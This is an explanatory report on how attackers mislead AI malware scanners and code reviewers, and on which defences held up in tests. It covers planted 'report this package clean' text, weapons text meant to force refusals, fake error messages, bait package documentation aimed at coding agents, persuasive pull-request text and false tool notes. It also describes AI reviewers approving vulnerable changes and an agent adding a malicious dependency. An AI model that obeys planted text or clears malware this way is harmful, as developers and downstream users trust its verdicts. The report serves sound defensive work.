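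Researchers disagree about what the text was meant to achieve. StepSecurity, in an analysis quoted by another company, Zscaler, reports that the text contained instructions for models to ignore the code below it and report the package as clean. Cohen (2026), a researcher at the software company JFrog, describes a Shai-Hulud sample from npm in *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away*. Its text imitated classified documents about weapon systems and contained no request for a safe verdict. Cohen concludes that the attacker wanted the model to refuse. Both accounts may be right, since they concern different files and Socket's description fits a text with both elements.

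Cohen also writes that the text was "not a comment", but Socket describes a block comment. He probably means that it wasn't an ordinary comment, because English sentences outside a comment or quoted string would normally stop a JavaScript file from running.

### How a refusal can hide malware

Developers train models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help building weapons. Many services also have a guardrail, a separate filter that examines the input and the answer and can replace the answer with a refusal. Both are meant to keep people from obtaining dangerous information.

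A malware scanner sends the suspicious file to the model in the same stream of text as its own request. If the file contains a passage about weapons, the model or its safety filter may react to that subject, even though the request was only to analyse a file. The scanner then receives a refusal instead of a verdict.

These refusals resemble a learned shortcut. In most conversations, a detailed passage about weapons is a useful sign that a request may be dangerous, but in a malware scan it doesn't indicate what the user wants. The comparison is tentative because no one has traced the refusals to a pattern in the training data. Shaib and colleagues describe the opposite error, in which a model answers a request it should have declined.

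Where the text appears in the file matters for some scanners. An agent that reads a file piece by piece may stop at the opening passage and never reach the harmful code. A scanner that sends the whole file at once gives the model all the code, and a filter can react to the passage wherever it is.

A refusal helps the attacker if the software around the model checks only for reported problems, finds none in the refusal and lets the package through, but not if the scanner holds the file for another check. In their test, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues similarly counted as benign the files that their scanners could not analyse.

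Refusals can also distort a scanner's measured performance. In a hypothetical example, a scanner flags 90 of 100 malicious files and clears the other 10. After attackers add the weapons text to all 100, it flags 30, clears 3 and refuses to answer for 67. Its detection rate among the files it classified is 91% (30 of 33), so a test that leaves out refusals would show no decline. But if the pipeline treats refusals as passes, 70 malicious files get through instead of 10.

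### JFrog's test of the refusal

Cohen and his colleagues gave their sample to several models in the ways people commonly use them: through chatbots, through an API (the interface other software uses to call a model), inside the coding agent Claude Code, and on a local computer.

| Model and set-up | Result |
|---|---|
| Claude, every set-up tested | Blocked |
| Gemini, through the API | Blocked |
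| Gemini, chatbot | Identified the malware |
| ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a local copy of Qwen | Identified the malware and the planted text |

The Gemini results show why a company should test a model through the same interface its scanner uses. Someone who tried the sample in Gemini's chatbot would have seen a correct analysis and might not have expected the API to block it.

In the blocked cases, the researchers could see the answer as the model generated it. The model had begun to point out the suspicious code, the disguise and even the planted text when a refusal replaced its answer. This partial analysis was correct, but the user never received it. The model had therefore read the harmful code, contrary to Cohen's statement that not one line of the file gets read.

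The test doesn't establish that the weapons text caused the refusals. Cohen notes that guardrails also react to malware, and the file contained real malware, so some set-ups might have blocked it without the added text. Testing the file without the text would show how much difference the text made, and testing a harmless file with it would show whether the text alone was enough to cause a refusal. Cohen describes neither control, and he doesn't give the model versions or the number of attempts. He warns that the results will change as companies adjust their guardrails.

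JFrog also tested models rather than complete scanning services. Neither Cohen nor Zscaler identifies a pipeline that let one of these packages through because a model refused. The weakness is plausible, and models did refuse in JFrog's tests, but the practical effect is unknown.

### What gave the packages away

Socket's *Shai-Hulud Descends to Hades* reports that the company's AI malware detection identified the Hades wheels. Such systems can combine several methods, so this doesn't show how a scanner that relied only on a language model would have done.

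Other signs of the attack did not depend on a model's answer. Endor Labs' *Shai-Hulud "Hades" Wave Hits Six PyPI Bioinformatics Packages via Stolen Tokens* describes six malicious package versions that the attackers published in under 60 seconds. They uploaded them with Bun, which was suspicious because Python developers normally use Python's own publishing tools. Endor Labs says it quarantined all six within 30 minutes.

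In JFrog's sample, the package supposedly contained only type definitions, which describe data and do not need to run anything. Yet it started a program before installation, used eval() to run a long disguised text as code, and depended on Bun for no apparent reason. According to the Socket analysis that Schneier quotes, searching for known patterns, analysing the code's structure and observing its behaviour all still worked. SC Media reports that Socket advised defenders to look for unexpected start-up files and recent Bun downloads. By then, Socket had counted 473 affected npm and PyPI files since 1 June.

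Planted text, such as the repeated notices in Cloudflare's scripts, is a warning sign, so a simple search for it could find some of these files. But the search might also flag material that security researchers use for testing, and attackers can reword their text to avoid detection. Socket has also reported an npm package that combines prompt injection, comments meant to trigger safety rules, and large amounts of filler text. The filler makes the input long, which is also a problem with Cloudflare's largest files.

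### False error messages in macOS.Gaslight

In June 2026, the security company SentinelOne analysed a backdoor for Apple computers that contained 38 fake system messages. SentinelOne's *macOS.Gaslight* attributes the backdoor with high confidence to a group aligned with North Korea. The backdoor could give its operator control of the computer, and it contained a script for stealing browser data and the file where macOS stores passwords.

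Some of the fake messages reported expired access, full disks, a lack of memory and repeated failures. Others warned of security problems in the analysis. The text also imitated the markers an analysis tool might put around a file to separate it from the tool's instructions. A model that accepted those markers as genuine might mistake the messages for reports from its own system.

These messages are false evidence about the analysis session. An agent might stop because they indicate that its tools have failed and that continuing is pointless. Skynet's text, by contrast, was a request for a particular verdict, and the weapons text seems designed to trigger safety rules. SentinelOne infers that the attacker wanted the agent to abandon, shorten or refuse its analysis. That is a reasonable inference from the invented errors and imitated markers, but SentinelOne reports no test on a scanner.

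Other descriptions present the inference as fact. OECD's *North Korea-Linked Gaslight Malware Uses Prompt Injection to Evade AI Analysis* (2026), an entry in a public record of AI incidents, includes an AI-generated summary stating that the malware causes AI tools to misread files or abort their analysis. SentinelOne's findings support only the claim that someone built the malware to do this.

Apple's built-in malware protection, XProtect, recognised the file by its hash, a short code calculated from the file's exact contents. SentinelOne does not credit the planted text with exposing the malware. Hash matching does not interpret text, but even a small change to the file produces a different hash. The static engines on VirusTotal still did not flag the sample when SentinelOne published its analysis, a month after the sample was uploaded.

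SentinelOne also reports that the leaked Shai-Hulud code contained a string meant to stop Claude Code from analysing it. If so, attackers' attempts to prevent a verdict predate the Hades packages.

### PromptMink and the choice of a dependency

A coding agent can also let malware into a project when nobody has asked it for a security verdict. Programs rely on packages written by others, called dependencies. An agent that needs a function may search for packages that provide it and then have to choose the one that fits the task. The documentation is a natural place to look.

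*Claude adds malware to crypto agent* (Pezo, 2026) describes a campaign that exploited this choice. The security company ReversingLabs, where Pezo works, named the campaign PromptMink and attributes it to Famous Chollima, a North Korean group. Over seven months, the company's researchers found more than 300 versions of 60 packages, many aimed at developers of cryptocurrency software.

The attackers divided the packages into two layers. A bait package offered working cryptocurrency functions and contained no malicious code, but installing it also installed a dependency that stole credentials. When npm removed one of the malicious packages in October 2025, the attackers republished its code under a new name that day and updated the bait to use it. This let them keep a bait package's reputation while replacing the part that scanners detected.

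This arrangement also limits what a security review of the bait can find. The bait's own code is harmless, so a model would have to follow the dependencies to discover the danger.

On 28 February 2026, a commit added one of the bait packages, @solana-launchpad/sdk, to a developer's automated cryptocurrency trading project. The commit lists Claude Opus as co-author. ReversingLabs also found a January post in which a bot said the same package had a function it needed. These are the two public examples Pezo gives of AI agents using the packages.

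The packages had detailed documentation that praised how well they worked. Pezo suggests that the attackers wrote it to appeal to coding agents, which is plausible but unproven, since good documentation also attracts human developers. He writes that the packages deceived agents more successfully than people, but he gives no rates for either. Public examples may overrepresent agents, because bots' posts about their work and commits that list an agent as co-author are easy to find.

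The co-author line doesn't show who chose the package. Claude may have selected it, or the developer may have asked for it by name. Such a line can also be faked. According to Datadog, the leaked Shai-Hulud code labels its malicious commits with an address that makes them look like Claude's work. Nothing suggests that this happened in the PromptMink case, but the label alone can't rule it out.

ReversingLabs did not test whether the documentation affected an agent's choice. Researchers could test this by offering agents several packages with the same functions and swapping their documentation. If the agents' choices followed the documentation, it would be the cause. An attacker could run the same kind of trial privately to improve a bait package before publishing it, much as the attackers in the study by Alexopoulos and colleagues could revise a pull-request description.

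The attackers created new signs of the malicious code by trying to hide it. They moved it from a small JavaScript file into compiled programs, which are harder for a language model to read. This increased one package from about 5 kilobytes to 85 megabytes, an odd size for a tool that supposedly validated data. Its documentation, written with a language model's help, also still contained the model's question about whether to disguise the documentation too. ReversingLabs extracted the hidden code with binary analysis, which examines compiled programs. In the company's own demonstration, Google's Gemini advised against installing the bait package once it had access to the ReversingLabs database, which supplied information missing from the package's documentation.

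## Which defences worked in tests

The simplest defence is to warn the model about misleading text. Others keep that text away from the model, check each claim in a separate step, or run the code to see what it does. Most tests of these defences counted how many of the detections lost to misleading text were recovered. A defence that simply made the model flag more code would also score well on that measure, so a convincing test must include harmless code too. Several of these tests included none.

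### Warnings and instructions

Bernstein and colleagues put a warning before every question in their test of altered textbook functions. It explained the attack, gave an example of a small bug in a familiar function and told the model to check the logic instead of relying on familiar structure. The table shows the percentage of program outputs that each model predicted correctly.

| Model | Altered function, no warning | Altered function, warning | Original function, no warning | Original function, warning |
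|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.9 | 8.3 | 93.5 | 92.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17.1 | 14.8 | 77.2 | 82.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.1 | 27.0 | 88.2 | 90.9 |
| Average | 16.7 | 16.7 | 86.3 | 88.8 |

The warning slightly raised average accuracy on the original functions, but it didn't make the models find the alterations. Claude gained almost 6 points on the originals and lost 2 on the altered versions. If the warning had made it read more closely, both scores should have risen.

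A general warning doesn't identify the misleading line, so the model would have to trace every familiar function to benefit from it. The original problem is that the model skips this tracing. The researchers gave the warning only to these three models, so its effect on reasoning models is unknown.

An instruction to ignore metadata is easier to follow, because metadata is clearly separate from the code. Shahriar and colleagues tested two such instructions in their simulated scanner, against forged metadata that combined a trusted author, a sentence about delays and a list of passed checks. The short instruction told the model in general terms to ignore metadata. The detailed one listed the places where misleading text could appear and warned that the person who submitted the code might have written that text. The next table shows the percentage of earlier detections that each model lost.

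| Model | No defence | Short instruction | Detailed instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 92.9 | 88.2 | 88.5 |
| LLaMA 3.3 | 97.2 | 87.0 | 69.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 92.6 | 83.1 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 88.7 | 87.0 | 67.8 |
| Mistral Small 3 | 74.7 | 64.3 | 39.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15.8 | 20.9 | 24.6 |
| GPT 5.2 | 33.1 | 17.6 | 8.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45.5 | 27.1 | 5.9 |

The detailed instruction worked well for GPT and Gemini. The five open models still lost 63% of their detections on average, down from 89%, and Claude lost more with either instruction than with none. An instruction that protects one model may therefore not protect another.

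The researchers applied the instructions only to vulnerable functions that the model had already flagged, so even the good results lack false positive rates. Gemini may have ignored the metadata, or it may have become more likely to flag any code. The second is a real possibility because a warning about a dishonest contributor is itself alarming context, and such context made most models in the same study flag harmless code more often.

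Liu and Gao tested defences against false notes from an analysis tool. Asking deepseek-chat to quote the relevant code before relying on a note raised its detection rate under false assurances by 11 percentage points, but the gain was not significant after correction for the number of strategies tested. Rewording every assurance as a claim that still needed verification raised detection from 64% to 82%. The model detected 16 vulnerable functions it had previously missed, but no longer detected one it had found before.

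The researchers had picked this wording as the best of four on the same 83 functions they used to measure its effect, so they repeated the test on 66 new ones. Detection rose only from 38% to 45%, with ten functions gained and five lost (p = 0.30). False assurances also did less damage in the new set, so the wording had less room to improve detection. The first result had looked very strong (p = 0.001 after correction), and a company could easily make the same mistake by tuning and testing its own prompt on the same small set of examples.

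### Redacting pull-request text

Redaction removes the misleading text before the reviewer sees it. Alexopoulos and colleagues got 32 of 33 pull requests approved by revising their descriptions, then resubmitted those 32 with empty descriptions. If the reviewer still didn't reject a change, the researchers also removed the commit message and code comments.

| Stage | Claude Code | CodeRabbit |
|---|---|---|
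| Approved with persuasive text | 17 | 15 |
| Description removed: rejected | 12 | 4 |
| Description removed: unclear | 1 | 2 |
| Description removed: approved | 4 | 9 |
| All three kinds of text removed: approved | 1 | 3 |

"Unclear" means the reviewer raised a lesser concern and recommended caution. The researchers treated these cases as not yet repaired and put them through the second stage.

The four changes that survived full redaction are the same four that had passed as plain reversals, with no persuasive text, so redaction could not have helped. The one that passed Claude Code involved a flaw that affects only a set-up the software's developers advise against. The other three passed because of a bug in CodeRabbit's review pipeline. When the researchers simulated a fix for that bug, CodeRabbit rejected all three changes in each of five reruns.

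That leaves 28 approvals that depended on the text, 16 from Claude Code and 12 from CodeRabbit. Removing the description changed 12 of Claude Code's approvals back to rejections, but only 4 of CodeRabbit's. Full redaction changed all 28 back.

The researchers also tried removing the description together with either the commit message or the code comments. Either combination was enough for Claude Code. CodeRabbit still approved one additional change when the code comments remained and a different one when the commit message remained. A project that uses CodeRabbit would therefore have to remove all three.

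Redaction needs almost no computing time, but it removes the author's explanation of what the change is for. GitHub's reviewer uses this kind of information to catch code that looks reasonable but doesn't do what the project asked for. A description can also reveal an attack. Claude Code had approved one of the plain reversals, but rejected it when the researchers added a misleading template, because it detected that the text described adding a protection that the code removed. After full redaction, Claude Code approved this change and no others.

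The study included no harmless pull requests, so it doesn't show how often a reviewer without descriptions would object to legitimate work. A project could review security without the description, then use it in a separate review of whether the change does what it is meant to do, but the researchers did not test this.

### Removing comments and renaming variables

Cloudflare recommends deleting all comments from a script before a model reads it, and replacing variable names with neutral ones so that a friendly name can't influence the verdict. It calls comment removal highly effective, but reports no test of either measure.

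Cloudflare's figures for scripts without added comments give a rough idea of what removing comments would achieve. With 20 reassuring comments in each script, removal would raise the most susceptible model's detection rate from 67% back to 90%, while the average of the seven models would hardly change. With 1,000 comments, removal would lower the average from 74.6% to 68.0%, because the comments had made most models more suspicious. A scanner could avoid this loss by recording an unusual number of comments before deleting them. At this volume, two of the frontier models also sometimes returned garbled text or a refusal instead of a verdict, which removal might prevent.

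Deleting comments would do little for scripts over 3 MB, where the models detected only 17.6% even without the notices. When shortening these files, Cloudflare advises keeping code that performs actions in preference to standard libraries. Cloudflare did not test this either, but a similar method helped in tests by Noirot Ferrand and colleagues.

Cloudflare also suggests asking the model whether a script is phishing or a proxy, instead of whether it is abusive. It reports that specific questions work better but gives no figures. Naming an offence also hints at the answer, so a test would need to include harmless scripts to check that the model hadn't just become more likely to say yes.

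*ALIBI* rejects removing every comment, on the grounds that earlier studies found comments help models detect vulnerabilities. It tested four less drastic defences against comments that an attacker revises after reading the detector's reasoning:

- An instruction tells the detector to treat all comments as untrusted.
- A longer instruction makes the detector reach a verdict from the code first, and change it only if it finds a real mistake in its own reasoning.
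- A separate call analyses the code with the comments removed, and the detector then receives that analysis as its starting point.
- Another model deletes any comment that the visible code can't confirm, before the detector reads the file.

The two instructions gave limited protection, while the separate analysis and the filter did substantially better. The longer instruction and the separate analysis are meant to produce much the same reasoning, but the separate call excludes the comments, so they can't influence the initial analysis.

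Both of the better defences add at least one model call. The filter can also delete true information. For example, a comment might correctly state that every caller checks a value first, but a filter that is given only the function cannot confirm this.

None of these measures helps when a model misreads the code itself. When Bernstein and colleagues replaced the names in their altered functions with random strings, the models still misread most of them.

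Renaming raised accuracy on the altered functions by about 7 points but lowered it by nearly 8 on the original ones. Almost all the familiar functions in a real project are unaltered, so renaming everything would probably cause more misreadings than it prevented. It may still be useful against misleading names, which is what Cloudflare intended it for.

### Checking each tool note in its own call

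False notes from analysis tools need a different remedy, because true notes can be useful. When Liu and Gao removed all assurances from the notes, deepseek-chat's detection rate with true notes fell by 10 points. Removal also didn't repair the damage from false assurances, because it didn't restore the correct warning that the false note had replaced.

Printing the source line that each note cited didn't help. The line contradicted the false claim, but the model didn't compare the two.

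The defence that worked checks the tool's claims against the code in a separate call before the review. The model receives the function and a numbered list of the claims. For each claim, it has to quote the code that decides it and mark the claim as confirmed, refuted or unclear. The reviewer then receives the confirmed notes as usual, the unclear ones with a label, and the refuted ones in a separate list under a heading that marks them as contradicted by the code.

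In the GPAC example, a false note describes a check on line 12. The verification call finds only a return statement there and marks the note as refuted. The reviewer then learns that the tool reported a check that isn't there.

Liu and Gao compared this method with three others on functions reserved for development. Showing the refuted notes raised detection under false assurances from 59% to 72%. Silently dropping them raised it by only 6 points. Having the model review the function before seeing any notes raised it by 5 points, and combining this review with verification raised it by 6.

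They then settled the method, hypotheses and analysis before running one test on 300 new pairs. These pairs included 141 vulnerable functions that could carry a false assurance.

| Model | Detection, ordinary notes | Detection, refuted notes shown | Functions gained / lost | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| deepseek-chat | 54% | 66% | 23 / 6 | 0.002 |
| qwen-plus | 78% | 84% | 15 / 7 | 0.13 |

The 12-point gain for deepseek-chat is convincing because the researchers chose the method without using these functions. The model's accuracy with true notes did not change. The gain for qwen-plus was half as large, and its detection rate with true notes fell by 5 points, but both changes could be due to chance.

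The improvement for deepseek-chat is larger than the drop caused by false assurances, which in the same test had lowered detection by only about 6 points compared with true notes. The extra gain probably comes from the list of refuted notes. When the list shows that the code contradicts a claimed check, the reviewer learns where a check is missing, and in these functions that is where the flaw is.

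Deepseek-chat rejected nearly half of the true warnings when it checked notes in this way, so a reviewer could find a correct warning listed among the claims not to rely on. Checking only the tool's guarantees would avoid this, since the model rarely rejected true guarantees, but Liu and Gao did not test that version.

The method doubles the number of calls, although the verification answers are short. This is a real expense for a pipeline that reviews every change, but it is much cheaper than having a person review every function.

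### Running the code or analysing it symbolically

The most direct remedy for altered functions is to run the code. Running the vowel check on the letter "u" returns False, however familiar the function looks.

Bernstein and colleagues discuss this defence but did not test it, and they doubt it is practical at scale. Running a program requires a controlled environment, valid inputs and often extra code to reach the relevant branch. Submitted code may be incomplete, and malicious code can be unsafe to run. Companies use language models partly to avoid this work.

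Symbolic execution treats a program's inputs as unknowns and works out the conditions under which each branch would run. This is difficult because 20 independent yes-or-no branches in sequence can produce more than a million paths. Bernstein and colleagues add that complicated data dependencies and calls to outside software make large projects even harder to analyse. They argue that if every verdict needed such an analysis, the pipeline would again be as demanding and complex as conventional program analysis.

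These objections are strongest for whole programs. The deception patterns in the study each receive a fixed input, so a tool could run the small function alone, without searching for inputs or exploring many paths. Deciding which functions to run is harder. Bernstein and colleagues also expect other versions of the attack to spread the misleading logic across several parts of a program, which would make this check less useful.

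A model that can run code can still be misled if it doesn't run it. The coding assistants that the researchers tried could have run the code, but the attack still misled them. A pipeline would have to make running the code mandatory and give the reviewer the result.

Even a correct run covers less than a security review. It shows only what happens for the chosen input, and many vulnerable functions behave normally until an attacker supplies an unusual one. It also can't show whether a proxy script has a legitimate purpose.

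### Training models to resist the shortcuts

A model that had not learned the shortcut would need none of these additions. Shahriar and colleagues name training as the most immediate next step, so that the verdict depends only on the code. In their notation, f(C⁺, S) should equal f(C⁻, S) for every piece of code S.

A model that calls all code vulnerable would meet that condition, so training would also have to reward the model for telling vulnerable functions from patched ones, which most of the tested models could barely do. The condition also conflicts with using tool notes and descriptions when they are true, as a good reviewer should.

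Removing repeated code from the training data looks unpromising as a defence against altered functions, because finding every form of the same algorithm would require the understanding of code that the models lack. Bernstein and colleagues also cite earlier work in which removing common patterns made models worse at new problems and did little to reduce the bias.

None of the six studies compared here trained a model to resist these errors. *ALIBI* shows that training a model to find vulnerabilities is not enough to prevent them. Two of its four detectors had this training, and revised comments succeeded in more than 90% of cases against all four.

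### Attackers who adapt to the defence

An attacker who knows about a defence can revise the attack until it works again. Most of the tests did not allow for this. Bernstein and colleagues, for example, kept the attack the same when they tested their warning. They describe the warning as a test of an "adaptive adversary", but by adversary they mean the person who uses the model to read the code.

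| Defence | Failure it addresses | Main cost | Tested with an adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning about altered functions | Familiar form | Almost none | No |
| Instruction to ignore metadata | False evidence from contributors | Almost none | No |
| Instruction to distrust comments | False evidence in code | Almost none | Yes, limited protection |
| Redaction of pull-request text | False evidence from contributors | Loss of the author's explanation | No |
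| Separate analysis without comments, or comment filter | False evidence in code | At least one extra call | Yes, much better than instructions |
| Separate check of tool notes | False assurances from tools | Twice as many calls | No |
| Running or symbolic analysis | Familiar form | Set-up and computing time | No test of the defence |

Alexopoulos and colleagues revised their descriptions against an unprotected reviewer and only then removed them, so they didn't test whether an attacker could adapt to the defence. This gap matters less for full redaction than for the other defences, because rewording can't help if the text never reaches the model. Removing only the description is weaker, because an attacker could move the argument into the commit message or the comments, and CodeRabbit's results show that either can be enough.

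After full redaction, the attacker still controls the code, so redaction would not have stopped the attacks in which Gong and colleagues revised the code itself. For altered functions, the closest thing to an adaptive test was switching the source of the patterns from GPT-4o to a reasoning model, which made the attack work against reasoning models too.

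## When a verdict triggers an action

A wrong verdict does harm only when a person or another program acts on it. If a model leaves comments for a developer, the developer may still notice a flaw the model missed. If the same model merges changes by itself, nobody checks the code again before it becomes part of the project.

### Ten thousand changes

Suppose a company receives 10,000 code changes, 50 of them vulnerable. The table uses the rates that Alexopoulos and colleagues measured for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, both with neutral wording and with an instruction that called the code secure.

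| Model and wording | Vulnerable, missed (of 50) | Harmless, flagged (of 9,950) | All changes cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5, neutral | 1.3 | 9,520 | 430 |
| Sonnet 4.5, called secure | 12.3 | 5,460 | 4,500 |
| Opus 4.5, neutral | 2.2 | 8,760 | 1,200 |
| Opus 4.5, called secure | 5.6 | 7,080 | 2,870 |

When the code is called secure, misses rise from about 1 to about 12 for Sonnet and from about 2 to about 6 for Opus.

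These numbers are only illustrative, because the test used long files, about half of them vulnerable, rather than a natural sample of changes. A stream of small, ordinary changes would probably produce far fewer flags, but the test can't show how many fewer.

The last column explains most of the rise in misses. Before any review, 0.5% of the changes are vulnerable. Of those Sonnet clears, 0.30% are vulnerable under neutral wording and 0.27% after the assurance. A single "safe" verdict is therefore about equally weak evidence in both cases. But Sonnet gives ten times as many "safe" verdicts after the assurance, and the harm depends on what the company does with the changes Sonnet clears.

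This calculation assumes that every change comes with the assurance, as would happen if the company put it in its own instructions. An attacker can usually add the assurance only to their own change. If it worked equally well in that case, the attacker's chance of getting past Sonnet would rise from 2.6% to 24.5%. The model would treat the other 9,999 changes as before, so the company would see nothing unusual in its overall flag rate.

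### Advising, ranking and deciding

When the model only advises, a developer who gets no warning about a problem can still use their own judgement. False positives matter too, because a developer who gets thousands of them will soon stop reading the warnings, including the correct ones.

A model can also rank changes by how suspicious they look, so that people review the most suspicious first. If the team has time for only 200 of the 10,000 changes, it won't review a vulnerable one ranked 250th. A sentence that lowers the model's suspicion ratings for all changes equally does no harm here, because the order stays the same. But a false assurance attached to one change can push it below the cut-off, even if the model still rates it as somewhat suspicious. False positives ranked near the top can also push vulnerable changes below the cut-off.

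The UK government's *When AI leaves the lab* describes a government trial of AI for cyber defence in which agents produced possible findings far faster than people could check them. Where the review of those findings was weak, the work fell on security teams that were already stretched.

When a pipeline acts on verdicts automatically, every error takes effect. If it merges whatever the model clears, all 12 of Sonnet's misses enter the code base. If it blocks whatever the model flags, it would stop 96% of harmless changes at Sonnet's neutral rates. No company would tolerate that for long, so it would have to make the model less ready to flag. That reduces detections when the model can barely tell harmless changes from the ones it should catch.

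An automatic block is also easier to undo than an automatic merge. A developer can appeal against a mistaken block, but a mistaken merge may go out in a release, and other projects may install that release before anyone notices the mistake. Alexopoulos and colleagues worry most about small packages that much other software depends on and whose few maintainers might start merging AI-approved changes automatically.

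A company can let the model hold a code change but not merge one. An attacker who submits vulnerable code gains only if the model wrongly calls it safe, and under this arrangement that verdict alone can't merge the code. False positives will still delay safe changes.

### Asking for the verdict more than once

Since a model's answer varies from run to run, a company might ask for several reviews and combine them. Claude Code approved the misleading pull requests in 76% of reruns. Let p be the probability that one review approves a change, and assume for now that the reviews are independent. A majority of three then approves with probability

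p³ + 3p²(1 − p),

which is about 85% for p = 0.76. Requiring five approvals out of five gives p⁵, or about 25%.

The majority vote makes things worse here because a single review is right 24% of the time. Voting makes the more likely answer even more likely, so it helps only when a single review is right more than half the time. CodeRabbit approved the misleading pull requests it reviewed in 66% of reruns. At that rate, the same formulas give 73% and 13%.

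Requiring unanimous approval reduces the danger, but it can also block good changes. The next table uses an illustrative 95% chance that a single review approves a good change.

| Rule | Misleading change approved | Good change approved |
|---|---|---|
| One review | 76% | 95% |
| Majority of three | 85% | 99% |
| Five out of five | 25% | 77% |

A single review would block about 500 of 9,950 good changes, and the unanimous rule would block about 2,250. Someone has to check the blocked changes, or work on them stops.

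The unanimous rule is also weaker against an attacker who knows about it, because they can copy the pipeline and revise the description until it passes five private reviews in a row. Each round of the attack cost Alexopoulos and colleagues less than $2 on average, so even with five reviews a round, the cost would deter few attackers.

### Errors that reviewers share

The 25% figure assumes that every misleading change has the same 76% chance of being approved in every review, but 76% is an average. If the model always approves 76 out of 100 misleading changes and always rejects the other 24, then a single review, a majority of three reviews and a unanimous five would all approve the same 76. Repeating the review would not help, because the model would make the same mistakes each time.

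Real reviewers fall somewhere between these extremes. The average of p⁵ over a mixed group of changes is at least the fifth power of the average p, so 25% is the best result five reviews could give at this approval rate.

The reruns of the plain reversals, which had no persuasive text, suggest that errors cluster on particular pull requests. All seven of Claude Code's wrong approvals fell on two of the 16 pull requests. If every pull request had carried the same risk, about ten of the 16 would have had no wrong approvals in ten reruns, but 14 had none. CodeRabbit's 11 wrong approvals fell on two of 13 pull requests. The same calculation predicts that about five pull requests would have no wrong approvals, but 11 had none.

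Using two different models should help more, provided that they make different mistakes. Suppose that each misses a share m of the vulnerable changes, and that a change gets through only if both miss it. The probability of that is

m² + ρm(1 − m),

where ρ is the correlation between their misses: 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if the models always miss the same changes. With Sonnet's 24.5% miss rate for both models, about 3 of the 50 vulnerable changes would get through at ρ = 0, about 8 at ρ = 0.5 and about 12 at ρ = 1. At that last value the second model is a pure expense.

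Nobody has measured ρ for these pipelines, but there are reasons to expect it to be well above zero. Altered functions chosen to mislead GPT-4o also misled Claude and Gemini. Two reviewers that read the same false description also share a source of error, even if different companies built them.

Changing what each reviewer sees may therefore help more than adding another model. A reviewer that never receives the description can't repeat its false claim, and running a function shows its actual result instead of the textbook one. These checks miss things too, but there is less reason to expect them to miss the same things.

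### When no verdict comes back

The software that merges or blocks code usually receives the scanner's verdict as a fixed field such as "malicious: yes". The model may instead refuse to answer, return garbled text, run out of time or receive a file too long to read. If the software blocks only on "yes", it treats each of these failures as a pass, including a refusal triggered by text in malware.

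Cloudflare warns of this risk for pipelines that need a structured answer before they block anything. It also excluded malformed answers when it calculated detection rates by comment density. The rate of about 99% for files with the highest comment density therefore counts only usable verdicts, and a pipeline that let files through after a malformed answer would catch a smaller share.

In the safer design, a "safe" verdict lets the action continue, an "unsafe" verdict stops it, and any other result holds it for another check. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's joint guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), recommends that an AI agent stop by default and pass the matter to a human reviewer when it is uncertain.

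If the pipeline holds every file that produces a refusal, an attacker could submit large numbers of them, and a team with a long queue may be tempted to switch the rule off. Sending each file to a second model first would shorten the queue, since models differ in what they refuse. The pipeline should still record the first refusal as weak evidence that the file is malicious, because ordinary code rarely gives a model reason to refuse.

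### What a human reviewer adds

A person who checks the model's work helps only to the extent that they examine it independently. If code reviewers missed flaws at the same rate as the medical students missed errors in the prescribing experiment, about 6 of Sonnet's 12 missed flaws would get past a person working alone, and more than 9 would get past one who had seen the model's clean result. These numbers are only a rough guide because reviewing code differs from prescribing medicine, but they suggest that requiring human approval for every change could catch far fewer flaws when reviewers see the model's result first.

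It may help for reviewers to write down their concerns before opening the model's report, since they can't defer to a report they haven't read. A company could also estimate how many flaws the model misses by having people review a random sample of the changes it cleared. But with only 12 flaws among 4,500 cleared changes, a sample of 100 would contain one less than a quarter of the time, so the sample would have to be large or concentrate on sensitive code.

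People can also check facts that aren't in the repository. A maintainer can ask the colleague who supposedly approved a change, or ask a customer what a proxy script is for. Such claims were the hardest for models to check, so people's time is probably better spent verifying them than rereading every line.

Alexopoulos and colleagues suggest that projects could stop running automated security reviews on pull requests from untrusted contributors, because a favourable review may create false confidence. Projects would then also lose useful reviews, since Claude Code and CodeRabbit rejected most of the reversed fixes when nobody argued for them. Keeping the reviewer's objections but ignoring its approvals would retain most of that benefit, if maintainers can avoid treating a lack of objections as approval.

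In many pipelines, the model's verdict also determines which changes get human review, because people see only the flagged ones. The Australian Cyber Security Centre advises that the people who design or operate the system, rather than the AI agent, should decide when the agent needs human approval. For code review, that could mean a person reviews every change to login or payment code, whatever the verdict.

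### Official guidance

The UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) wrote the Australian document, published in May 2026, with Australian, American, Canadian and New Zealand agencies. It covers AI agents in general and advises organisations to use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Actions with moderate stakes should need approval from several agents, and those with high stakes should also need a person's approval. Approval from several agents is a weaker safeguard if they make the same errors, so it works better if they rely on different evidence.

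The agencies also warn that agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often, and recommend a standard format for these descriptions without persuasive language. In the PromptMink case, a bait package's documentation may have influenced a coding agent in a similar way.

David C, a technical director at the NCSC, makes a more fundamental argument in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the NCSC published in December 2025. SQL injection has a reliable remedy because a database can keep its commands separate from the data a visitor enters, but a language model has no such separation. He calls models "inherently confusable" and doubts that anyone will ever fully prevent prompt injection. He recommends limiting what a misled model can do, using safeguards that don't depend on a language model. If the remaining risk is too great, the task may not suit a language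 model.

He also repeats a rule, taken from an online discussion, that a model should have no more privileges than the person whose text it is processing. An unknown contributor can't merge code into a project, so under this rule a reviewer that has just read the contributor's description can't either. It could still comment or ask for a human review.

In later interim advice, dated 20 August 2026, the NCSC similarly told organisations not to rely only on a model's built-in safeguards, to keep human oversight of higher-risk activity and to make sure they can halt an agent at once, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. The NCSC is still preparing formal guidance. When AI is used to find vulnerabilities, it recommends having both AI and humans check the results, according to Digital Watch's *UK’s NCSC urges caution on using AI to detect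 software vulnerabilities*.

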